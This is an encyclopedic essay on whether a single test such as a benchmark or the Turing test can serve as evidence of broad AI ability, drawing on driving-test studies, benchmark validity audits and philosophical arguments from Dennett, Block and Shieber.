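# Proxy tests for broad intelligence: whether one benchmark can stand for many unmeasured capabilities

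## What a proxy test claims

A proxy test is a test whose result people take as evidence about abilities that the test does not itself measure. People use proxies when they cannot directly test what they care about, which is usually the case in artificial intelligence (AI) because nobody can try a system on every task it might meet. Researchers have therefore proposed single hard tests, such as Alan Turing's conversation test, that are meant to show that a machine can do many other things. Whether any one test can support such a broad conclusion depends on how the inference works. The driving test is a useful example because most people already trust it as a proxy.

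### The driving test

In the British driving test, a candidate drives for around 40 minutes, according to the government's guidance page *What happens during the test*. They also read a number plate at 20 metres, answer some questions about vehicle safety and reverse the car. Based on this test, the state lets people who pass drive alone for decades, including at night, in snow and on roads where the examiner never saw them drive.

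The inference works mainly because of what happens before the test. Baughan and Sexton, in *Driving Tests*, a 2001 study for the British government, point out that the test permanently screens out few people, because most of those who fail practise more and retake it until they pass. They argue that its main function is to make learners get enough training and practice before they drive alone, which matters more because Britain requires no set amount of either. For nearly everyone the easiest way to pass is to learn to drive, and a person who has learned to drive can do many things the test did not cover.

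The examiner's verdict is a rather poor measurement on its own. Baughan and Sexton had 366 candidates take a second test within a few days of the first, and told neither the candidates nor the second examiner the first result. Only 64% got the same result both times, probably because one serious fault is enough to fail and many candidates take the test when they are only just good enough. Suppose a candidate makes serious faults at random, averaging one per test. The chance of making none is then e⁻¹, or about 37%, and two tests agree with probability 0.37² + 0.63², or about 53%, barely above the 50% expected from coin flips.

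The link to later accidents is also loose. Among about 30,000 people who had passed, Baughan and Sexton found no relation between the number of minor faults on the test and the number of accidents in the next six months for men, and only a weak one for women. People with many faults drove less, and a relation did appear after adjusting for age, mileage and night driving. In Ohio, *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) found that each extra failed attempt before getting a licence was associated with 11% more crashes in the first two months after licensing and 8% more over the first year.

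Ohio also requires applicants under 18, but not older ones, to complete 8 hours with a driving school and 50 hours of practice. Drivers licensed at 16 crashed 27% less in the first two months than those licensed at 18, even after Walshe and colleagues adjusted for test scores and failed attempts. That fits the idea that preparation matters more than the road test, but doesn't clearly support it, because drivers licensed between 21 and 24, nearly all without the training, crashed even less.

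If passing a driving test indicates wider driving skill mainly because of how candidates prepare, a pass should no longer be good evidence of that skill when candidates can pass without the preparation. The British authorities have acted as if they believe this. In 2010 they stopped publishing test routes online, and a minister said that learning the routes by rote would not teach people to drive "safely and independently" (BBC News, *Driving test routes no longer available online*). From January 2012 they also stopped publishing the written theory test's questions, so that candidates could not simply memorise the answers (government notice, *Changes to the theory test*).

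A driving test is harder to interpret when a machine takes it. In May 2012 a Google car passed a test that Nevada officials had set for self-driving vehicles. Google had chosen the route and limited the road and weather conditions, and its engineers took control twice, according to the driving log made public in IEEE Spectrum's *How Google’s Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*. Even without those allowances, a pass would have meant something different from a teenager's, because an examiner can assume that a teenager knows what a child chasing a ball is likely to do next, but could not assume the same of the car.

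### Benchmarks, validity and severity

In AI the usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. GSM8K, a well-known example, is a set of grade-school math word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides it into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (answering the problems) and a metric (whether the answer exactly matches the correct one). Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For GSM8K, it is how well exact matches on these problems reflect mathematical reasoning. The term comes from psychology, where researchers write questionnaires to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as personality.

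A benchmark is narrow if people treat its result as evidence only about the task it contains. A dataset of photographs to sort into given categories can be read this way, and so can a chess rating, which measures how well a player does against other chess players. Shared benchmarks in AI began as narrow ones. From the mid-1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, sponsored contests in speech recognition and machine translation in which everyone trained on the same data and a referee scored the results. A good score meant that a system transcribed or translated well, which was what DARPA wanted to know.

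Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. For example, a model that does well on a set of mathematics problems is said to "have" mathematical reasoning. Researchers do this because few people care about the problems except as evidence of whether the system can do mathematics, which bears on whether it can do their taxes or teach their children.

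How strongly a pass supports the broader reading depends on what else could have produced it. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo makes this a general requirement, building on Karl Popper's term "severity". In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) argues that data support a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with the data and would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false. For an AI test, severity is how unlikely a system is to pass if it lacks the ability the test is meant to reveal. A test is less severe if a shortcut is available, meaning a way to pass that uses little of that ability, such as memorising the route.

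Mayo borrows an example in which someone sees one white swan and compares two hypotheses: that all swans are black, and that 90% of swans are white. The sighting refutes the first, which makes the second look good by comparison, but it doesn't rule out that 30% or 60% of swans are white. In the same way, a high score on a benchmark may rule out that the model was guessing, while leaving open that it had seen the answers or picked up some regularity in how the questions were written. The test is severe only against explanations it could have shown to be false. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) turns this into a procedure for checking whether an algorithm predicts what its users want predicted. The check is designed so that an algorithm that predicts something else will very probably fail it.

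Severity also depends on who is taking the test. The driving test is fairly severe for people, because they have few ways to pass it without being able to drive. The same test would be much less severe for a machine whose makers had mapped the route beforehand.

### Whether a dataset can represent general ability

A narrow benchmark can become a proxy without any change to its questions. The standard example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from 2009. The task is to sort pictures into categories, some as specific as individual dog breeds. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) shows how much more people read into it. One of ImageNet's creators described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, and others cited rising scores as a sign that the field was moving towards general-purpose AI. The same happened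 with GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE, two suites of English-language tasks. SuperGLUE has eight tasks, four of them question answering, but when a Microsoft model passed the human score on it in January 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI."

Raji and colleagues think this reading is a mistake in principle. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They argue that a benchmark of general ability likewise can't cover all it claims to, because any dataset is specific, finite and tied to the place and time of its making.

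Raji and colleagues base much of their case on how people built the datasets. GLUE's makers started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and dropped those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. One would expect tasks that represent language understanding to be chosen systematically, from some theory of what it involves. A good score on GLUE therefore shows only that a model can generalise across the tasks in GLUE. Larger datasets can be unrepresentative too. ImageNet was far larger than its predecessors, but 45% of its images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks to concrete, well-defined tasks and study broader abilities by other means, such as systematic analysis of the errors a system makes.

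The obvious reply is that nobody asks a sample to contain everything. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends benchmarks on this ground: testing every input is infeasible, so a sufficiently representative set of examples has to do. Opinion polls work like that. But a pollster has a population to sample from, and it is not clear what the population would be here. The difficulty shows up in the definition of generality that Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose, which is a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks:

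E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is how well model M does on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Q is the weight given to each task. Once Q is chosen, one can estimate the average score by drawing tasks at random according to it. There is no agreed Q for "everything a mind can do", and any benchmark involves an implicit choice of one. Raji and colleagues seem to be right about this.

Their argument does not rule out proxy tests, though, because a proxy need not be a representative sample. Forty minutes on the roads around a test centre do not represent a lifetime of driving, but they work as a test because people who can handle those roads can usually handle others. One might explain such a connection by assuming a single underlying trait. Dhar and colleagues call this assumption "realism" about intelligence and find little support for it. But a proxy only requires that the abilities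 tend to occur together in the systems people actually test, whatever the cause. We cannot learn whether they do from arguments about datasets being finite.

### Four claims

People who offer a test as a sign of general ability may have any of the following in mind, and often slide from one to another:

- Passing proves that a system has broad ability.
- Passing makes it likely that a system has broad ability.
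- Failing proves that a system lacks broad ability.
- Scores rank systems correctly on abilities that nobody has tested.

Passing a test proves broad ability only if no system without broad ability could pass. That is a strong claim, and a single counterexample refutes it, as chess programs did for chess.

The claim that a pass makes broad ability likely is more modest, and it can be quantified. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a system has the ability after a pass equal the odds beforehand multiplied by P(pass | ability) / P(pass | no ability). Suppose that one system in ten has the ability, that 90% of those pass, and that 5% of the others do. A pass then raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67%. If a shortcut becomes known and 45% of systems without the ability pass, a pass raises the probability to only about 18%. (Mayo would keep severity separate from this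 calculation, since for her it measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is.) In practice, nobody knows how often a new kind of machine would pass without having the ability.

The strength of a failure as evidence depends on a different quantity, the chance that a system with the ability would fail anyway. A pass can therefore be weak evidence for the ability even when a failure is strong evidence against it, or the reverse. Lukas Donkers, a game designer for the ARC Prize Foundation, made a similar point about the foundation's ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. In Push to Talk's interview piece *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, he said that a solved ARC-AGI-3 would not mean that we have AGI, but that while it stands unsolved "you can be very confident that we don't have AGI." At the time, all leading models had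 scored below 1%.

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Dhar and colleagues describe as parity with human intelligence across a wide range of abilities. In the same piece, the foundation's president, Gregory Kamradt, defines it more strictly as AI that can do anything a human can. Under his definition, it follows almost by logic that a system that cannot solve the games is not AGI, because people can solve them. Under the looser definition, a system might match people across a wide range of abilities and still fail these games. Push to Talk also mentions that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was then saying that AGI had already arrived. Huang and Kamradt may disagree about what machines can do, or they may just mean different things by AGI.

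A test-taker can also fail for reasons other than a lack of ability. In the British retest study, 20% of the candidates failed and then passed within days. An AI system can fail because of its harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and may use during a test. Kamradt's team deliberately gives models very little help of this kind because it thinks AGI would not need it, but concedes that it "had to draw the line somewhere". So a failure on ARC-AGI-3 shows only that a model failed under those conditions.

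The claim about rankings doesn't require a definition of AGI or a pass mark. It could be true even if every system on the list performed badly, and a ranking may be all that a buyer choosing between two models wants. The claim can also be false for a test that is demanding in other respects. Dhar and colleagues compared scores on two earlier ARC-AGI tests with LMArena, which ranks models by how people judge their answers, and found that the model with the higher ARC score was not necessarily the one people preferred.

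### What benchmark makers offer as evidence

A benchmark paper should ideally say which of these claims the benchmark can support, and why. To see whether such papers do, Bean and colleagues searched the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences up to 2024 and screened the results partly with a language model. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed the remaining 445 articles, each of which introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed one. Of these articles, 53.4% presented evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

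The 53.4% figure is, if anything, generous, because the reviewers counted weak evidence, such as authors suggesting that their design better captured what users want. Fewer articles made the more telling comparisons, with 35.2% comparing their benchmark to others of similar phenomena and 31.2% comparing it to a more realistic setting. Nearly half of the articles that defined what they were measuring used a contested definition. The 16.0% figure is the most relevant to rankings, because without an estimate of error a reader cannot tell whether one model is better than another or scored higher by chance.

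The audit leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). A missing argument for validity also does not make a benchmark invalid. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, though they think scores on it have probably risen partly because test questions got into the models' training data. They also fault its makers for not analysing models' errors, and ask for more clarity where people extend the result to logical reasoning.

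A benchmark's scores can show that its label is wrong. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks with the same label rank models alike and those with different labels rank them differently. BBQ is meant to measure social bias, but its accuracy scores ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. A developer who reports BBQ accuracy as evidence of low bias may mostly be reporting that the model reasons well.

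Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked models about as similarly as benchmarks of the same capability did. This counts against the benchmarks' construct validity, since tests of different capabilities should rank models less similarly than tests of the same one. But it is rather encouraging for a proxy test, because if a knowledge test ranks models much as a reasoning test does, a score on either helps predict the score on the other.

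We need evidence to judge how much a benchmark score indicates about unmeasured capabilities, and for which systems. That evidence includes philosophical argument, the record of tests that machines have already passed, statistics across many models, tests borrowed from psychology, and training experiments. It also includes what happens to a public benchmark once developers compete on it, and how well high-scoring systems do at paid work.

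## The argument from a severe test

The best-known proxy test for a thinking machine comes from Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to discuss, so he asked instead whether a machine could do well in a parlour game. Philosophers have argued ever since about what a win would prove. Much of the argument is about the word "intelligence", but a good part is about the more general question of when success at one task is a reason to expect success at others.

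### Turing's game

In the imitation game, an interrogator questions a person and a machine in another room, knows them only as X and Y, and has to say which is which. The questions can be about anything. The machine is meant to mislead the interrogator, while the person tries to help. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

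Those figures, which people often treat as the pass mark, belong only to Turing's forecast, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. It adds that whoever runs the game can make it longer, repeat it or set a higher standard. In a BBC broadcast in 1952, Turing described a simpler version in which a jury questions one contestant at a time. The contestant is sometimes a real man, so that the jury can't just answer "machine" every time.

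Turing allowed that a machine might think and still fail the imitation game. He noted that a man pretending to be a computer would give himself away by being slow at arithmetic, and that a machine might likewise think very differently from a man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, which would lose as soon as the interrogator asked whether it was a machine. Failing the game is therefore weak evidence that a machine can't think, and the debate is mostly about what passing shows.

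### One ability or many

In 1964, the philosopher Keith Gunderson objected that winning the imitation game is a single accomplishment. He compared a machine that wins it to a vacuum cleaner that a salesman calls "all-purpose" and demonstrates by sucking up bits of dust. A customer could fairly ask what else the vacuum cleaner can do, and sucking up more dust wouldn't answer the question. Similarly, we might reasonably want to see the machine do something else before we say that it thinks.

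Whether this is a good comparison depends on what it takes to hold a conversation. René Descartes argued in 1637 that it takes something quite general. In a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he calls reason a "universal instrument" that works in all kinds of situations, whereas a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action. He concluded that it is practically impossible for a machine to have enough parts to act in all the situations of life as reason lets us act. According to the foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2008), Turing may have borrowed the test from Descartes.

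Descartes argued that responding sensibly to whatever comes up requires either a general ability or an enormous stock of special-purpose devices, and that the second is not feasible. We can use this argument without accepting his views about machines. If the argument is right, the imitation game is a severe test of general ability. Vacuuming is not such a test, because a device can suck up dust perfectly well without being able to do anything else.

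The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2004), in *Can Machines Think?*, first published in 1985, calls this idea the "quick-probe assumption". It holds that nothing could win the imitation game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. On this view, the judge asks about a few matters to learn about the rest, much as an examiner watches forty minutes of driving to learn how someone drives in general.

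Dennett explains the assumption with a test for great cities. A city is great if, on a randomly chosen day, one can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat *quenelles de brochet à la Nantua* (pike dumplings in crayfish sauce) for lunch. Dumplings are not what makes a city great, but a city that offers everything on this list on an ordinary day almost certainly also has good libraries, universities and many other restaurants. The listed items make a useful test because they are hard to have without the rest and much quicker to check.

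Dennett recognises that a city could cheat. If the chamber of commerce of Great Falls, Montana, wanted the town on the list, it could hire some musicians, some basketball players and a cook, and rent a cheap Rembrandt. The test works because cities don't ordinarily do this. It would fail if many towns cared about being on the list and had the money to buy the items separately.

Dennett held that the test was meant as a challenge that should satisfy any sceptic, and that philosophers were wrong to treat it as a definition and look for imaginary counterexamples. He also warned against weakened versions. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a note to an AI mailing list, summarises his conclusions that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used" and that weakened versions are "everywhere in the air". A test in which the judge may ask only about the weather, or has been told not to press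 too hard, is closer to Gunderson's dust example. Organisers of conversation contests have usually imposed limits of this kind.

The quick-probe assumption seems plausible, but it is an empirical claim, and it is harder to defend for machines than for cities. We know what else cities with orchestras tend to have because we have seen a lot of cities. In 1985 nobody had seen a machine that could pass an unrestricted test, so nobody could check what else such machines could do, and Dennett had to argue from how much ability holding a conversation requires.

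### Open questioning and fixed lists

How much a test demands depends on whether the person taking it can prepare answers. Anyone who knows the questions in a 60-question written examination in advance can memorise the 60 answers. Even when the questions are new, they may be of a few familiar types. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) wrote a fairly elementary program that regularly scored close to the human average of 100 on a variety of IQ tests. They point out that the questions in such tests, unlike those in a conversation, are typically independent of each other, and suggest that IQ tests may be comparatively easy to automate because giving one takes little intelligence.

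In a conversation, the judge can use each answer to choose the next question. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) gives a simple example in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. Early in the conversation, a judge tells the contestant, "My name is Pradeep", and says that a question about it will come later. The judge could have given any of a huge number of names. A program that works entirely from prepared replies needs a separate continuation for every combination of a name with whatever else the judge might say in between. Storing the name and retrieving it when asked is much more efficient, but a program that does so has a small working memory, which is a real ability that it can use in other conversations too.

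Open questioning can make a test severe because each new kind of question makes it harder to pass through preparation alone, compared with having the ability. With enough kinds of questions, having the ability becomes the easiest way to pass, as it is for most people who take a driving test.

An expert can test a program more severely than a casual questioner can because the expert knows the shortcuts. An expert who suspects that a program is picking up on keywords can ask questions in which the keywords point to the wrong answer. If the suspicion is that the program has only read about the world, the expert can ask what French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, calls "subcognitive" questions, which draw on the associations people build up over a lifetime of experience. For example, a judge might ask which of two invented words sounds more like the name of a disease. People have opinions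 about such things without being able to say where they got them. French argued that such questions could reveal even physical differences between the contestants, and that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as humans do.

French's questions make the test harder, but they don't help much with measuring general ability. A machine could be excellent at mathematics, medicine and planning and still have odd opinions about invented words. If it failed for that reason, we would learn only that it hadn't lived a human life, which we already knew. A judge who wants a proxy for broad ability should ask questions that a machine without that ability would get wrong, and ignore differences that only reveal that it is a machine.

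Turing may not have wanted expert judges. His prediction mentions an "average interrogator", and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that his test disallows the tricky questions computer scientists use to unmask chatbots. One of its examples is the question of who was defenseless in "John Wilkes Booth shot Abraham Lincoln because he was defenseless". If this reading is right, Turing's original test is less severe than the one Dennett defends, and passing it would be weaker evidence.

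### The machine that looks everything up

Even with an expert judge and no limits on the questions, a pass doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block gave the standard counterexample in 1981, though the computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched it in 1956. Typing speed is limited, so there are only finitely many things a judge could type in a one-hour test. Block imagines programmers who write one sensible reply to every possible opening remark, perhaps what a fictional Aunt Bertha would say. They then do the same for every remark the judge could make next, and continue until they have covered the whole hour.

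The result is a tree with a branch for each thing the judge might say at each turn, followed by a single stored reply. The machine converses by following the branches that match the judge's words and typing the stored replies. It would pass every one-hour test with any judge. Yet Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the people who wrote the replies did all the thinking.

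McDermott estimates the size of the tree. If the judge can type up to 500 characters per turn, using any of 95 keyboard characters, including the space, there are 95⁵⁰⁰ possible remarks, or about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸. Most of those are gibberish. Allowing only strings built from the 10,000 most common words, with a few invented words and some punctuation, reduces the number to about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ for a single turn, and the number of branches multiplies with each further turn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDermott arrives at about 10²²²⁷⁸ nodes for a conversation of 50 exchanges in the version of the paper published in 2014. By comparison, the volume of the observable universe is only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, where a Planck length is roughly the smallest meaningful distance in current physics.

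Nobody will ever build Block's machine. Whether that matters depends on what passing the test is supposed to show. If passing is supposed to logically guarantee intelligence, an imaginary machine of any size is a valid counterexample. But if passing is only supposed to make intelligence very likely in a machine that someone has actually built, a machine that can't exist doesn't lower that probability.

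McDermott also doubts that the machine would be unintelligent. Suppose that cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind. A programmer could then transform it step by step into a table that gives the same replies, by computing everything in advance. McDermott thinks anyone who grants mental states to the original program should grant them to the table as well, so we cannot simply assume that the table lacks them. Block might answer that the table no longer does any of the processing that made the original intelligent. The dispute doesn't make much difference for a proxy test, because both sides agree that the table would give good answers, and a user who wanted good answers could use it.

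A more practical worry is a program somewhere between a lookup table and a mind. Block suggests that a hybrid with a smaller tree and some tricks might do as well as most people. McDermott replies that no one has described tricks that would shrink the tree enough, short of serious research on how people represent knowledge and keep track of a conversation. He suspects that people who believe in the tricks have seen a simple chatbot program and vaguely imagine one ten times longer.

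McDermott is right that canned responses would not be enough, but his reply shows only that the known tricks are inadequate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar gap in the argument from size. Even if physics rules out a complete table, it may allow other ways to simulate intelligence. A system might compress the regularities of human conversation into a manageable size without acquiring the abilities people use to produce it. We can't determine whether such a system is possible by counting the nodes of Block's tree.

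### How many questions are enough

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts Block's point about logic in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), then asks how much weaker the test is than a logical proof. His answer uses the interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which one party convinces another of something by answering random questions.

Suppose Peter says that two complicated networks have different structures, and Victoria has no practical way to check. She picks one at random, jumbles it so that only its structure remains, and asks Peter which one it was. If the structures differ and Peter can tell them apart, he will always be right. If they are the same, the jumbled network gives him no clue and he can only guess. His chance of guessing right in all of 20 rounds is about one in a million. Victoria never gets an ordinary proof, but she can make her chance of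 being fooled as small as she likes by repeating the test.

Shieber applies this to a general capacity. If we throw 100 darts at random at a partly red dartboard and 75 land in the red, it would be surprising if less than half of the board were red. The board stands for all the sequences of things a judge might say, and the red part for those to which the machine would respond sensibly. We want to know how much of the board is red, including the parts where no dart has landed.

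Say that a machine has the general capacity if it can handle at least half of all possible questions, and that it passes if it handles at least three quarters of k questions drawn at random. (Each "question" may be a whole conversation.) A false pass happens when a machine that can handle less than half of them gets lucky with the draw. Such a machine will on average fail on more than k/2 of the questions. To pass, it must fail on no more than k/4, which is half that number. A standard result called the Chernoff bound limits the chance that a count of independent events with mean μ falls short of the mean by a fraction δ or more:

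P(false pass) < e^(−μδ²/2)

With μ = k/2 and δ = 1/2, the exponent is −(k/2)(1/4)/2, so the bound is e^(−k/16). More generally, if the required capacity is a and the pass mark is b, the bound is e^(−ck) with c = (b − a)²/(2(1 − a)). Raising the required capacity towards the pass mark makes c smaller, so the test needs more questions for the same confidence, but the chance of error still falls exponentially with the number of questions.

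The bound is also rather cautious. The last column of the table gives the exact binomial probability of a pass for a machine on the boundary, which can handle half of all possible questions.

| Random questions | Upper bound on a false pass | Exact chance at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 in 520 | about 1 in 3.5 million |
| 300 | about 1 in 140 million | about 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10²⁷ | about 1 in 10⁵⁸ |

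For 300 questions, Shieber gives a figure of 1 in 10¹⁰, as does the shorter version of the argument, Shieber (2006), *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*. This is an error, as the formula gives a bound of 1 in 140 million. Shieber adds that at a rate of 1 in 10¹⁰ one could test a population the size of all humanity and expect no false passes, but the formula's bound would allow nearly 60 among eight billion. The error doesn't weaken the argument, because the exact chance is far smaller than either number.

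This addresses the possibility of luck, but Block's machine doesn't rely on luck, because it can handle every question. Shieber therefore adds a step to rule out memorising. A machine that stores its replies needs room for a reply to each thing the judge might say, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so a judge could say roughly 2ⁿ different things in n characters. At some length, storing replies to even half of them would take more storage than exists.

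That length is surprisingly short. Shieber supposes that the universe could store one bit in every cube a Planck length across, which gives at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, and rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. The base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is about 670. A conversation of 670 characters, or about 140 words, takes less than a minute to speak, but a machine the size of the universe could not store replies to half the possible conversations of that length. Even if the storage estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the required length would rise only to around 800 words. Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so that the tables could fit inside a head. Shieber replies that, under current physics, a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, however finely its matter divides.

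Both steps are needed. Physical limits on storage alone can't exclude a machine that has memorised replies to just the questions it happens to get, because those replies would take up very little room. Drawing the questions at random lets us generalise from them to the much larger set that nobody asked, and only the replies to that larger set would be too many to store.

Shieber concludes that Block is right about logic but that Dennett may still be right about the test. Shieber claims only that Block's argument fails to show that the test is insufficient for intelligence, not that the test is sufficient. That seems fair. Shieber's argument rules out random typing and complete memorisation, the two ways of cheating that engineers are least likely to try on a test of any real length. It doesn't rule out the more practical possibility of a compressed system that converses well by some other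 unintelligent means.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee applies only to the set of questions we sample from. If we draw questions at random from one-minute text conversations, a high score shows that the machine can handle most such conversations, but not that it can drive, find a fault in a boiler, or keep a project going for a month. More questions drawn from the same set would only measure more precisely how well the machine handles those conversations.

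Conversation can cover any subject, which makes the Turing test broader than most. A judge can ask the machine to play chess, explain a contract or write a poem, and Turing himself imagined questions about chess. But a machine that can talk about boilers may not be able to repair one, and a machine that can plan a month's work may not notice in the third week that the plan was wrong. To infer the second ability from the first in each case, we need the quick-probe assumption again, and the calculation does not support it.

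Even within conversation, the calculation needs a random draw, which is hard to define. If every string of characters had the same chance, almost all the draws would be gibberish, as McDermott's count shows. The sensible response to gibberish is to say that one didn't understand, so a program that answered every question with "Sorry, I don't follow" would pass with close to full marks, without having the capacity that anyone had in mind. The draw should favour questions that people might really ask, but then someone has to decide how much weight each kind of question gets. Dhar and colleagues' definition of generality has the same problem.

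Human judges don't draw questions at random. Shieber acknowledges this in a footnote and says that judges who build each test on what they learned from the last can in theory reach much smaller rates of error. An expert who looks for weak spots probably does learn more per question than a random draw would reveal. But the formula no longer applies, so someone who relies on the expert's skill can't claim the very small error rates in the table. If the judge is lazy or predictable, the error may be much larger than the formula gives.

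A high average can also hide a complete failure at one kind of task. Suppose that 1% of the questions on the board require the machine to detect that it has been given false information, and that it always fails these. The chance that 100 random questions include none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even if a few come up, the machine will pass easily, because the pass mark allows 25 failures. The guarantee limits how much of the board is red, but the red could be anywhere. Someone who plans to use the machine for one job would do better to ask 100 questions about that job.

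Anyone who relies on the result has to trust whoever asked the questions. Shieber points out that a judge can keep to a topic the machine's programmers have prepared, which produces a transcript that impresses outsiders but is worthless as evidence. People in the field call this a "cooked demo". Shieber says the only way to be sure a demonstration isn't cooked is to ask the questions oneself. His other example is a six-line program that takes two tests at once and passes each judge's messages to the other. The program understands nothing, but both judges have a sensible conversation because they are talking to each other.

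### Machines built to pass

The argument so far has not depended on why a machine can hold a conversation. One critic of the Turing test thinks it should, and compares the judge to a school inspector assessing the all-round education of a class of 14-year-olds. The pupils compare factions in the French Revolution intelligently, answer questions on prime numbers quickly, and can all play passable pieces from *The Magic Flute*. The inspector is about to approve the school when it comes out that the head teacher expected these questions, because the inspector seldom varies them, and that the pupils have spent three years studying only eighteenth-century France, number theory and Mozart operas.

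The pupils do know a lot about the French Revolution, and the inspector measured that correctly. The mistake was in the inference to geography and chemistry. Pupils who are good at three unrelated subjects have usually had a good education in the others, but the head teacher made that untrue at this school. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

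The critic thinks the same applies to the Turing test, because nearly everyone who might build a conversational machine has heard of it. If nobody had, and a machine built to track rats across a city unexpectedly passed the test, we would have good reason to think it was intelligent. It's hard to see how such a machine could discuss poetry without some quite general ability. A machine designed to pass the test doesn't give us the same reason, because its makers would have used any method that worked, including ones that are useful for nothing else.

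In the odds set out earlier, the rat-catcher and the purpose-built machine differ in P(pass | no ability). This is close to zero for the rat-catcher but may be substantial for the purpose-built machine, since its makers were trying to make it pass whether or not it had the ability. Two machines could therefore give exactly the same answers and warrant different conclusions. We reason the same way about Great Falls and its rented Rembrandt.

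A defender of Turing can reply that the inspector was just a bad judge. If he had asked unpredictable questions on every school subject, the head teacher would have had to teach every subject, and the pupils would have had the all-round education the inspector was looking for. This reply is good but limited, and it repeats Shieber's argument. If the questions are drawn at random and the head teacher doesn't know them in advance, a high score shows that the pupils can answer most of the questions on the board, whatever their reason for learning to.

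But the reply works only for what is on the board. If the inspector wanted to know whether the pupils could look after a younger brother or hold down a summer job, it would still matter whether they had studied in the usual way or had trained for inspections. That inference depends on which abilities tend to occur together in pupils with the same history, and a different history can break the connection without changing any examination answer. So how a machine was trained matters least for the abilities that the test samples directly, and most for the ones it was supposed to stand for. Researchers can study how much difference this makes in practice by training systems for a test and seeing what else improves.

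The critic proposes varying the tests and keeping them secret so that designers can't plan for them. That would help, but a machine that did well on many unfamiliar tests would be convincing partly because we had measured more of its abilities directly and had to infer fewer.

Argument alone can refute the claim that passing a conversation test logically proves broad ability. Block's machine is a counterexample, whatever real computers are like. Argument can also show that a well-run test with many unpredictable questions is strong evidence of an ability to answer questions of the same kind. But it can't establish the quick-probe assumption for machines that people actually build. Whether a machine that can converse, or do well on some other hard test, also has the other abilities depends on which ways of passing engineers find first, and before 1950 there were no machines from which anyone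 could have learned that.

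## Earlier tests that machines passed

Since 1950, machines have passed several tests that people once thought would require general intelligence. Three are especially well documented: beating the world chess champion, passing for human in a typed conversation, and working out what a pronoun refers to. In each case, someone said in advance what passing would show, so we can compare that claim with what else the machine could do.

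### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page. The next year Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor." (Ensmenger's 2011 paper *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* quotes the line but dates it to 1973.) All the strong players at the time were people, and many thinkers took a person's skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence.

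In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program made only for chess would ever beat everyone (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. This is Dennett's quick-probe assumption, applied to chess instead of conversation.

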